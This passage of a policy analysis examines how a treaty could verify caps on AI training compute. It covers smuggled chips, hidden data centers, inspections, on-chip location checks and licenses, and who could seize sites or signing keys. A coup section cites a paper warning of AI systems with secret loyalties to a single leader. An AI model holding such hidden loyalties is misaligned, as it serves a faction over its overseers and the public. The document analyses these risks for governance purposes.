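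They also use the ownership records to estimate how big a hidden cluster could be. Much of the untraced 4.5 million probably belongs to companies that a more thorough search would identify, leaving on the order of a million H100-equivalents. This is an upper limit based on the records, and they have no evidence that such a cluster exists.

Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, failing to detect a single small site is tolerable, because any site too small to detect would need years to exceed the cap. A hundred hidden sites of 1,000 chips each, working together, could exceed it in about four months, plus any time lost because of the distance between them. Under MIRI's cap, a single container with 100 H100s would need only 117 days.

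### Chips that have already slipped through

Large numbers of chips have disappeared from the records during several years of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

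Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Nearly half of these come from a single American case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false and raised it to account for smuggling that nobody has noticed, which gave a median of 530,000. The second estimate multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese gray market by how many chips each might sell, which gave a median of 700,000.

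The result depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the alleged chips reached China, that rate implies 600,000 smuggled chips in total. A rate of 10 percent would imply 1.5 million, and a rate of 80 percent would imply fewer than 200,000.

Other estimates are in the same range but not independent. In June, CNAS (2025) reported 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data patchy and likely unreliable. Epoch AI based its gray-market model on the CNAS work, and the newsletter ChinaTalk used it as the starting point for an estimate of 452,000.

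Searches of documents alone find much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. That would be around 430 chips at $31,000 each. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

Comparing two countries' trade records works better. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the gap were all AI servers, it would pay for about 100,000 chips at the same price. Customs records sometimes differ for innocent reasons, such as offices classifying the same goods differently, but a verifier would want to ask about a gap this large.

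The same subtraction works for a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2023 to November 2025, according to figures quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unexplained. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of the unexplained GPUs may have gone to China.

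In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a server rack with 72 Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data center. It had identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later, the rack's Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had traced the numbers to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai.

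The paperwork for the original sale seems to have been in order. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte shipped the rack as a sample unit and says it had the export permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. Malaysia admits it has no specific law against re-exporting chips. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* reports that a new American rule has required licenses since November 19 for advanced chips sent to or moved within Malaysia and four other countries.

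At 2.5 H100s per chip, the rack equals about 180 H100s. It could reach MIRI's cap in about two months, and roughly a year passed between its shipment and its discovery. It would draw around 160 kilowatts, far too little to find by satellite. Financing documents revealed it because someone had used the equipment to raise money. A government running a secret project would not need a loan, so this kind of evidence is better for finding chips hidden by businesses than by states.

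The government of the country where smuggled chips end up may know about them. Selling them is legal in China, and if Beijing joined an agreement, it could order their owners to declare them. Washington would then have to decide whether the declaration was complete, using records that often end at a warehouse in Malaysia.

### Chips from factories outside the count

Reconciliation can also fail if a factory's output never enters the total. The most important case today is China's own chip industry. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips this year, according to an article by David Feith for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

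That is a small share of world production but a lot of computing power. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, even the low figure equals 155,000 H100s, which could perform almost 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. So a compute limit that left out Chinese factories would not work at any of the proposed caps. China would have to admit inspectors to its chip and memory plants, or at least let them count what left the plants. Under the rules that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, a plant that nobody could track would have to stop production.

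They think a secret factory for frontier chips is currently infeasible because it would be too large and complicated to hide. A less advanced one might become useful if the computation needed for a dangerous model fell far enough. It would still be bigger than the data center its chips went into, so the verifier would probably lose the ability to find hidden data centers before losing the ability to find hidden factories.

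The MIRI Technical Governance Team relies on cutting off the supply of chips to countries outside an agreement. It argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all took part, no other country could make state-of-the-art AI chips. Hidden chips and those held by outsiders would also wear out and not be replaced.

But wear alone would be too slow. If a fifth of 100,000 hidden chips failed each year, about 33,000 would be left after five years. If the computation needed for a given capability also fell threefold each year, those 33,000 could do what 8 million chips do now. Waiting for hidden chips to fail therefore helps only if the agreement also slows research on algorithms.

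### Tips and challenge inspections

People can reveal a hidden site that is too small for satellites to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and counted five that protect whistleblowers. MIRI's draft would also offer them asylum.

The chance of a tip depends on how many people know about the site. If each insider has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in any year, the chance that at least one does so is 63 percent with 100 insiders and under 10 percent with ten. Small sites employ fewer people and also leave fewer physical traces, so tips and searches for physical traces tend to fail together.

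A reward could raise these odds. If it doubled each person's chance of reporting to 2 percent, the figures would rise to 87 and 18 percent. The verifier could set the reward as a share of the chips' value. Reuters reported in April that a server with eight B300s cost around $1 million on China's gray market, as TechRadar notes. At that price, a 10 percent reward for exposing 1,000 of these chips would be $12.5 million. The reward should stay well below the market price, or people could make money by buying chips, hiding them and reporting the hiding place. Paying only after inspectors found the chips would discourage false tips.

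To act on a tip, inspectors need the right to visit undeclared sites. Such visits are called challenge inspections, and most of the eight proposals include them. In MIRI's draft, the parties combine whistleblowers' reports with their own intelligence and can demand access within 24 hours if they have a credible concern.

In 24 hours, the owner of a small site could drive away a container with 100 H100s. The owner of a larger site could also take out the chips, but could not remove a 10 MW cooling plant in that time and would have trouble explaining the building. Challenge inspections therefore work best for sites of about the size that satellites can already find. At smaller sites, inspectors would have to look for less obvious signs, such as a power connection much too large for the business that supposedly uses it.

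Inspectors also cannot make up for poor information by making more visits. At ten challenge inspections a week, visiting 30,000 possible sites would take 58 years.

Secret government projects are the hardest case. The staff may work on a closed base and live under surveillance, and asylum is little use to someone who cannot leave the country or whose family would stay behind. Even if a tip got out, inspectors would need the host government's permission to enter the site. A refusal would not prove that there were chips inside, so other states would have to decide what to do without knowing whether there were.

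## What each method reveals, and to whom

A state that turns inspectors away may be hiding chips, but it may also be protecting secrets unrelated to the agreement. Harack and colleagues call this the tradeoff between transparency and security. The tradeoff is mild when a check reveals only what the agreement requires or what foreign intelligence agencies already know, and severe when it also exposes something the state considers vital, such as the location of a military computer.

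Consolidation would put the burden of disclosure on a few companies, since inspectors at about a thousand large data centers would see much of what those companies do. On-chip controls could extend it to the owners of tens of thousands of small sites, though remote checks reveal much less about each owner.

| Method | Whom it covers | What the recipient learns | How often | Who receives it | Can the owner tell? |
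|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Everyone working at a declared site | Layout, number of chips, work routines | Continuously | International or foreign staff | Yes |
| Cameras | Anyone who comes near the chips | Movements of chips, cables and people | Continuously | The verifier | Yes |
| Power sensors | The site's operator | When the chips are busy, and perhaps with what | Continuously | The verifier | Yes |
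| Recorded network traffic | The operator and its users | Hashes, and a verdict on samples | Continuously, with samples checked later | The verifier; the data themselves go to a secure facility | Yes |
| Location check | Every registered owner | Rough position, and whether the chip is on | Perhaps daily | The chip maker or the verifier | Yes, if the code is open |
| Utilization and configuration data | Owners who run the software | Workload, temperature, faults, firmware version | Nearly in real time | The chip maker | Yes, if the code is open |
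| On-chip proof | Owners of chips with the device | One agreed conclusion | Once per job | The verifier | Only if the owner can check the device |

### Inside an inspected building

Counting the chips in a large data center reveals little, because a rival could estimate the number from the site's power supply. Inspectors would have to learn much more under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, which would allow some training below the cap if developers used only approved methods. To look for new methods, inspectors would have to understand how a company trains its models, which may be its most valuable secret. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result 7.2-fold. An inspector who learned of an idea like that would still know it after leaving the site.

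If a person has to look at confidential records, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the verifier's representative read them in a controlled room while the owner watches, and take away only what they remember. This would protect a terabyte of model parameters very well, but not a training method that fits on a page.

Inspectors must also look beyond the AI servers. Baker and colleagues would have them check data centers for hidden rooms. They also suggest comparing a company's declared work with its business, since a major AI developer that claimed to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would look suspicious. To make that comparison, the verifier needs to know how the company divides its computing budget.

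Power sensors cannot read code, but they can show when a company trains its models. Suppose 100,000 H100s are busy for sixty days and achieve 40 percent of their peak speed. They perform

10⁵ chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 5.2 × 10⁶ s ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A competitor who obtained the readings could estimate the size of the company's next model before its release, though the chips might also have been doing many smaller jobs.

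*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that a computer's power use, heat, sound and electromagnetic emissions leak information about its work when nobody is trying to disguise it. The paper leaves open how much they reveal when an operator does try to disguise the work. An honest company might therefore lose more privacy to sensors that measure these signals than a cheating company would.

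Network recorders can reveal less to the verifier, who sees only hashes in the design by Cankaya and colleagues. But that design does not cover the search for secret transmitters, so guards would still have to search people and rooms.

### What a dispersed chip reports

A ping reveals roughly where a chip is and that it has power. Fleet Intelligence, the Nvidia service that includes a location tool, collects far more. Nvidia says it records each chip's power use, temperature, utilization, memory traffic and faults, the state of its network links, and the versions of its drivers and firmware. The service also checks the integrity of supported chips daily or on demand. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reports that the power data include very short spikes.

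Checking the locations of 12 million chips once a day would give the verifier 12 million records daily. Recording their utilization once a minute would produce 17 billion a day. An analyst could see from the location records which chips had moved. The utilization records would also show when each laboratory was busy and how many chips it was using.

The data go to a portal that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia originally described the service as software that customers would choose to install and manage, and that could read data but not change anything on their machines. Owners can see what the program collects, because the code is public and they can save a sample of the output, but they have no assurance about who will see the data after Nvidia has them.

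Neoclouds outside the United States must now install it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will use it during US export-control inspections. An American firm, subject to American law, would then hold a Malaysian company's operating data. Nvidia also runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service, DGX Cloud, so it may compete with some of the companies that tell it how busy their chips are.

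Rivals who signed a treaty would need a different recipient, because a Chinese laboratory is unlikely to agree to send such data to Nvidia, or an American one to the Chinese government. An international body could hold the records, but intelligence services would have good reason to try to steal them.

### What must hold for a private proof

Supporters of on-chip controls think a chip could avoid most of this exposure by proving a fact about its work without disclosing the work itself. O'Gara and colleagues say a chip might report things such as the amount of computation, the data and the training techniques used, and that the hardware could let outside auditors test a model without seeing its parameters. The sealed device that Petrie and colleagues propose would keep its detailed receipts private and release only a general statement.

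For this to work, the owner has to trust the device as much as the verifier does. The verifier worries that the device will send false reports, and the owner worries that it will send more than the agreed statement. Harack and colleagues warn that proving a new on-chip function has no hidden purpose may be extremely difficult. Chip makers guard their designs closely, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Taking apart a sample chip reassures owners only if the chips they keep are identical to it.

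Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about devices outside the chip. A network recorder doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so both sides could supervise its production in an older type of factory.

The owner also needs limits on what the verifier can ask. Suppose the verifier knows only that a training run used between 10²² and 10²⁷ FLOP, and may ask as often as it likes whether the total was below a given amount. Each answer can halve the remaining range, measured in powers of ten. After ten answers, the range is

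5 ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.005 powers of ten,

so the verifier knows the total to within about 1 percent. No single answer reveals much, but together they disclose almost exactly the number the owner wanted to hide. An agreement would have to fix the questions in advance.

Some questions may also need human judgment. Petrie and colleagues accept that people may have to read the device's receipts if it cannot convert them into the statement the verifier wants. The owner would then need the same kind of controlled room as an inspected site.

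Consolidation can offer similar privacy through the shared data center that Harack and colleagues propose for checking confidential records. Network recorders or security features in existing chips could show that the records are genuine. Both versions require people to inspect the owner's hardware and then monitor it continuously, so inspectors would need access to the building even in the chip-based version.

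### Whether reporting chips become a surveillance system

O'Gara and colleagues, who want more research into on-chip controls, warn that governments could use badly designed ones to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. Hoefer fears that location tracking would create a worldwide record that exposes sensitive sites more than it protects them. Other critics compare location tracking to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read people's messages.

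The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, argues that a location ping would place a chip within about 50 miles and could not show what the chip was computing. Companies would hold the data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group also argues that operators already record each GPU's power use, which could reveal training schedules, so a rough location would reveal little more.

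Locating a chip to within 50 miles works well when the only question is which country it is in. A circle with that radius covers about 7,900 square miles, a little less than New Jersey. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had cleared the bill for the annual defense package by early December 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bill, wants officials to be able to tell which country an exported chip goes to.

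Under a treaty, the verifier would need a register with the address of every declared chip. Pinging a chip would only help confirm its listed address, so the register is more sensitive than the ping results. Gathering chips into inspected sites requires a register too. A rival government would also want the ping results to go to the verifier rather than stay with the company that sold the chips.

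Rough locations can reveal more when combined. If 10,000 chips in an almost empty region respond on the same day and later stop responding together, anyone with the records can learn the cluster's size, its approximate location and when it shut down.

How many computers are monitored depends on which chips the rules cover. According to O'Gara and colleagues, high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them could leave nearly every other computer alone. But Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are almost as capable as those chips.

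Scher and colleagues expect ordinary home computers to become dangerous eventually if algorithms keep improving at their present pace, and say that monitoring these computers would not be morally desirable. This is one of their reasons for restricting research. But restricting research would shift some of the surveillance from machines to people, because governments would interview researchers and gather intelligence on their work. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

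### Four owners

A hyperscale operator, a company such as Google or Microsoft with very large data centers, could keep most of its chips where they are under either approach. The addresses of its largest sites are often public, so location checks would reveal almost nothing new. It mainly has to protect its training methods and its customers' data, so a private proof would be especially valuable to it. It could also afford experts to examine the device. Until such a proof is ready, the limits on network speed that Scher and Thiergart describe would be less intrusive than a review of the company's code.

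Consolidation is a much bigger change for a university with 100 H100s. Once the chips were in a secure facility, the researchers could no longer open a server, rewire the cluster or attach their own equipment. If a machine failed, they would have to wait for someone else to restart it. Moving 100 terabytes of patient records or unpublished results to the facility, where foreign inspectors work, would take more than nine days at 1 gigabit a second.

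If the university kept its chips under on-chip controls, the verifier might learn only that they were still on campus and how much computing they had done. A higher cap could spare the university both forms of monitoring, because 100 H100s would need centuries to reach the highest proposed cap. O'Gara and colleagues prefer to focus on the largest developers rather than startups or academics. Whether the university loses its machine room may therefore depend more on the cap than on the choice between inspectors and on-chip controls.

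A small firm with 16 H100s falls just within the exemption in MIRI's draft, so it would have more privacy there than under the registry that Rahman recommends. If inspectors also visited 1 percent of small sites each month, the firm would have an 11 percent chance of a visit in any year. Utilization data could be sensitive too, because if the chips served a single product, a fall in their use would reveal a fall in demand. But the firm could easily lose its exemption under MIRI's draft by upgrading, since 16 B200s equal about 36 H100s, and it would then have to hand over its hardware, like the university.

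A military laboratory has reasons to resist both approaches. Harack and colleagues expect armies to object to a rival knowing where all their AI chips are if they consider the chips crucial to their power. Even in peacetime, that information could help someone plan a cyberattack. Inspectors might also see nearby weapons or other equipment, so Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from such things.

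Location checks are no easier for the laboratory to accept, and they may not work if its computers have no outside connection. The Chip Security Act would allow a company's certificate instead. That may satisfy the US government about an exported chip, but a rival would not trust an army to certify its own laboratory.

Harack and colleagues suggest researching data centers in containers that an army could move to undisclosed locations. Monitoring hardware inside would report on the chips without revealing where they were. This would address the army's main objection, but the verifier would have to give up location checks and rely heavily on the monitoring hardware.

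### Which intrusion a suspicious state would refuse first

No government has yet negotiated inspections of this kind for AI chips, so the best evidence comes from arms control. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared they would learn how his security services worked, and that foreign powers would use this information to attack his government. Harack and colleagues also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to gather information about the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets. In both cases, the concern was that inspectors might learn more than they needed to. By contrast, Washington and Moscow accepted the INF Treaty's inspectors, who had to stay outside the missile factories.

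Chip companies have objected more to remote control than to location checks. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports Nvidia's view that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors because hackers could exploit them. A year later, Nvidia was requiring some customers to use its location tool.

Some businesses in the region may accept this with little protest. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia. He said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs, though he worried that the wider American rules could vilify an entire region. A company that needs American chips has a strong reason to agree, but a government that already has its chips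 would get much less in return, mainly the assurance that its rival was under the same limits.

A suspicious government would probably first refuse anything that revealed where its military chips were or brought a rival's inspectors into its military laboratories, which would be a problem for both approaches. It might next refuse a sealed device from a rival's company, because it could not be sure what the device sent. Cameras and network recorders in a commercial data center should be easier to accept, since the host can take one apart and test what it transmits. A great power could therefore find on-chip controls harder to accept than inspectors at civilian sites, even if the controls revealed less. Letting both sides design the sealed device together, as Aarne and Petrie propose, would remove part of the objection to it.

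## Seizing the sites versus capturing the control keys

Even if both sides designed a sealed device, somebody would have to hold the control key used to sign its licenses. Guarded sites can work without such a key, but soldiers can seize them. Either approach creates something worth capturing, so before signing an agreement, governments would want to know who could capture it.

### Using chips and denying them to others

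A group that takes over a data center cuts off the previous users and can run its own programs on the chips, provided it has electricity, cooling and engineers who know the system. A group that only wants to keep others from using the chips has an easier task, since it can cut the power.

A license allows a chip to compute but does not control what it computes. Someone who copies the license key can unlock chips they already have, but gains no access to chips held by others. They also cannot stop those chips, because the legitimate authority still has the key and can keep issuing licenses. Stopping those chips would require controlling every copy of the key or making its other holders refuse to sign licenses. A key that signs firmware is more dangerous, because its holder could write software that chips would accept as genuine. That software might do much more than stop the chips, though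 the attacker would still need a way to install it.

An agreement could also require licenses for the chips in guarded sites. Anyone trying to take over the chips would then need both the site and the key to use them, but could deny them to everyone else with either one. Combining the two systems therefore makes misuse rarer but shutdowns more common. Suppose that in any year there is a 5 percent chance that someone seizes a site and, independently, a 1 percent chance that someone takes the key from its holders. The chance of both, which would allow misuse, is 0.05 percent, while the chance of at least one, which would allow a shutdown, is about 6 percent.

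### Attacks on data centers so far

On March 1, 2026, Iran attacked data centers run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. The US military runs some of its work on AWS. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that, according to Iran's Fars News Agency, Iran chose the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported its enemy's armed forces.

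More attacks followed. Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* describes another reported strike on Bahrain, which came a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards publicly threatened American technology companies in the region. In April, Amazon's whole Bahrain cloud region went offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that AWS said in mid-September it could no longer recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. AWS had divided its Bahrain computers among separate zones so that one failure would not stop the rest, but the damage spread across several zones.

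The strikes denied computing power to its owners without giving Iran any. Coup plotters in Myanmar had also wanted to deny access, in their case to the internet. *A Digital Firewall in Myanmar, Built With Guns and Wire Cutters*, a New York Times report from February 2021, describes soldiers raiding data centers before dawn on the day of the coup and ordering technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet. Some soldiers cut wires without knowing what they were for. These were telecommunications sites, not AI clusters, and the soldiers would have needed far more help from the staff to run a cluster. But the raids show that a faction may go after data centers in the first hours of a coup, and that switching them off takes little expertise.

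### Destroying sites to enforce an agreement

If a government kept breaking a compute limit and would not let inspectors back in, other states might bomb its data centers, which they could find from the register. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call a version of this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state refrains from racing for dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt.

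The Iranian strikes suggest that an attacker could shut down a data center without destroying its chips. Data centers depend on outdoor cooling units and generators, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, says that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline. AI data centers are usually larger than the cloud sites that Iran hit. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* gives an estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt of AI capacity. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100s, which needs about 100 megawatts, would cost at least $5 billion, and a few drones might stop it for months.

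But chips can survive the loss of their chillers, and the owner could move them to another building. A strike would also be an act of war, which few governments would risk against a nuclear power. Emirati officials have since discussed putting data centers underground and placing drone defenses near them. These precautions make sense for a country within 200 miles of Iran, but they would be just as useful to a government that planned to cheat and expected a strike in response.

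Bombing would not work against tens of thousands of small sites. An authority could stop the chips there without hurting anyone by refusing to renew their licenses, as long as the owners had not defeated the controls.

### Four actors who might try

The table compares what each actor could achieve. It assumes that chips in guarded sites need no license, and that licensed chips obey one.

| Actor | What they take | Speed | Visibility | Chips gained | Chips denied to others |
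|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host government | Sites | Hours | Obvious | All those on its soil | The same chips, to owners and foreign users |
| Host government | A copy of the key | At once | Perhaps none | Its own chips, free of limits | None |
| Coup faction | Sites | Hours | Obvious | Those in the sites it can run | The same chips |
| Coup faction | The signing office | As licenses run out | May look like a fault at first | None beyond those it holds | All chips that use that key |
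| Chipmaker's home state | Sites | Hours at home | Obvious | Those on its soil | Capacity that foreigners rent there |
| Chipmaker's home state | The signing office | As licenses run out | Obvious once chips stop | None abroad | Foreign chips that use that key |
| Outside thief | Chips from a site | Hours | Likely at the next count | As many as the thief can carry | The same chips |
| Outside thief | A copy of the key | At once | Perhaps none | Any that the thief or a customer already has | None, unless the thief destroys every copy |

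### A host government leaving the agreement

Suppose a country with two million H100s in declared sites leaves the agreement. If the chips need no license, its government can use all of them the same day and reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest proposed cap, in six days. The other members would know immediately that something was wrong but would have less than a week to respond.

If the chips needed licenses from an outside authority, they would run until their licenses expired. The sample license in Petrie's firmware design lets each chip perform 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If every chip had just received one, together they could perform

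2 × 10⁶ chips × 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP = 10²⁷ FLOP,

which is exactly the highest cap. With licenses that lasted only a day, the limit would be 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is well below the highest cap but still 170 times the one in MIRI's draft, so under a low cap even daily licenses would not stop a departing state in time.

A government that planned to leave would therefore try to steal the key while it was still a member. Its rivals might not notice until much later, because its chips would behave as if they had valid licenses. In this case, key capture would be worse for the other members than an open seizure, which at least gives them a warning.

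### A faction attempting a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize power. Past plotters needed soldiers and officials, many of whom could refuse to help, but AI systems might eventually do much of the work those people did. They warn of AI systems loyal to a single leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful AI. The last danger is directly relevant to the question of who controls the chips.

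A faction that seized one site with 100,000 H100s might be able to run a leading model there. If each copy needed 16 chips, roughly what the largest open models need, the site could run 6,250 copies at once, each serving several users. The faction would have to win over or coerce the engineers, and foreign inspectors at the site would probably raise the alarm. In a country with two million chips, the faction would hold only 5 percent of the total, and the legitimate government could use the rest against it.

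If the faction captured the signing office, it could renew licenses for its own site and refuse everyone else. Its share of the working chips would then rise from 5 percent to nearly 100 percent as the other licenses ran out, without it occupying another building. A handful of officials might be enough to do this, whereas taking twenty large data centers would require troops at each. Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI because it reduces the number of people whose cooperation a plotter needs, and a badly designed licensing office would do the same.

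But the plotters would have to hold the office until the licenses expired. If licenses lasted six days and expired at different times, half the chips would still be running after three days. The army could retake the office in that time, and a second office with its own share of the key could keep issuing licenses. An attempted coup is one of the few cases where longer licenses are safer.

### The chipmaker's home state

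The United States has no more control over a guarded site in China than any other foreign country. It can stop selling replacement chips, but the chips already there will keep working. If the chips needed licenses signed by an American company, the US government could order the company to stop signing them.

Under the CNAS proposal, either the manufacturer or a regulator would renew such licenses. CNAS considers it an advantage that the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips is in a few allied countries, because only those countries would have to agree to put controls into every new chip. But other countries would then depend on them for permission to use the chips as well as for supply.

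In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman makes this objection to American plans to track exported chips and disable them remotely. He calls the plans an enormous transfer of power to the United States and compares the chips to the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allied air forces fly. The plane has no kill switch, but it needs American updates and intelligence data, which Washington could withhold. The comparison suggests that a buyer may depend on the seller's government even without a license key. With chips, however, withholding updates would take effect much more slowly than withholding a license, since an existing cluster can run for years without new firmware, while a license might last six days.

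### The kill-switch dispute of 2025

This fear became public in the summer of 2025. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report that China's internet regulator had met with Nvidia over "serious security issues". The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. The regulator was concerned about the H20, a chip Nvidia makes for the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

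Nvidia replied in English and Chinese with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company denied that its GPUs had kill switches or backdoors and argued that they never should. It said a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that users could not control, a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", and a single point of failure in chips that hospitals and air-traffic systems rely on. It also cited the Clipper Chip, in which researchers had found fundamental flaws.

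In the quoted statement, the Chinese regulator offered no evidence of a remote shutdown feature. When Nvidia announced its optional location software in December 2025, it repeated that neither it nor anyone else could disable its GPUs remotely (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*). The software does track chips, but it does so openly, unlike a hidden tracker.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act answered that they did not want a kill switch either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund pointed out that the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. A chip that failed a location check would keep working. The group also defended the bill by citing Nvidia's own statement that optional software under the user's control is not a hardware backdoor.

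This is a good answer for location checks, though the group overstates it by saying that the bill forbids kill switches. The sentence it quotes says only that the bill does not require them. The answer also does not help defend operating licenses, because a license that an outsider can refuse to renew is effectively a kill switch for the owner. Two proposals go further than the bill and would turn the location check itself into a kill switch. Barnett suggests that governments require new chips to prove their location in order to function, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose something similar for chips that move to unauthorized areas.

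CNAS replies that on-chip controls need no secret access, because the owner can know what the license does. That answers Nvidia's complaint about hidden features, and states that had agreed to the licenses in a treaty could hardly call them a backdoor. But a license system with no hidden features still has the single point of failure that Nvidia describes. Whether that risk is acceptable in a treaty depends on how well the signers protect the key.

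### An outside thief and the record of lost keys

A criminal group could hardly occupy a guarded data center. It could perhaps steal a few servers, or break into the network and secretly use some of the chips, but inspectors might notice if they compared the chips' activity with the declared work.

A stolen key would be far more valuable. Someone with 10,000 smuggled H100s that had stopped for lack of a license could use the key to restart them and reach the cap in MIRI's draft in 28 hours. The thief could also sell licenses to other owners. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also describes the opposite danger, that an attacker could destroy every copy of the key and permanently stop all the chips that relied on it. At $31,000 per H100-equivalent, disabling all 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count would ruin about $630 billion of hardware, so even threatening to do it could be powerful blackmail.

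Technology companies have lost signing keys before. In 2022, thieves published two of Nvidia's certificates for signing software, and criminals used them to make malware look like genuine Nvidia programs. In 2023, hackers who had broken into the Taiwanese computer maker MSI published private keys that it used to sign firmware. The security company Binarly found that the leak included keys for Boot Guard, an Intel feature that checks a computer's firmware when it starts. Manufacturers fix the matching public key in the hardware, so MSI could not simply replace it on machines it had already sold. In 2024, Binarly reported that hundreds of device models relied on a leaked key from the firmware supplier American Megatrends, even though the supplier had labeled it as a test key that nobody should trust.

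None of these keys controlled whether an AI chip could run, and a treaty's signing offices would presumably guard theirs much better than a computer maker does. But a state's intelligence service would also try harder than the thieves in these cases did. The Boot Guard leak is the most worrying precedent because the hardware could not accept a replacement key. The security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would have the same limitation, since designers would wire the public key into the circuit. An owner could not substitute a different key, but the chip would also keep accepting signatures made with a stolen private key.

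The paper recommends giving each batch of chips its own key. If two million chips were split evenly among twenty keys, a thief who stole one key could unlock at most 100,000 chips. Those chips would need four months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with six days for all two million. The protection would disappear if the authority kept all twenty keys in the same vault. Separate keys would also help little under MIRI's cap, which 100,000 chips could reach in three hours.

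### Spreading sites and disabling seized chips

States could limit what any one government could seize by placing sites in several countries. If the two million chips from the earlier example were in four countries, with 500,000 in each, a host that seized its share would need 23 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP instead of six. That would give the others more time, and they would still have three-quarters of the chips.

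But more hosts also mean more governments that might seize a site. If each had a 2 percent chance of doing so in a given year, spreading the chips over four countries would raise the chance of at least one seizure from 2 percent to almost 8 percent. The smaller seizures might be worth the greater risk under the highest cap, but not under MIRI's, which 500,000 chips could exceed in about half an hour.

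Sites in different countries may also share an operator, and the government of the operator's home country can claim legal authority over all of them. If one American company ran four sites, Washington might order it to stop serving foreign users at all four. The agreement would therefore have to spread the sites across different operators as well as different host countries.

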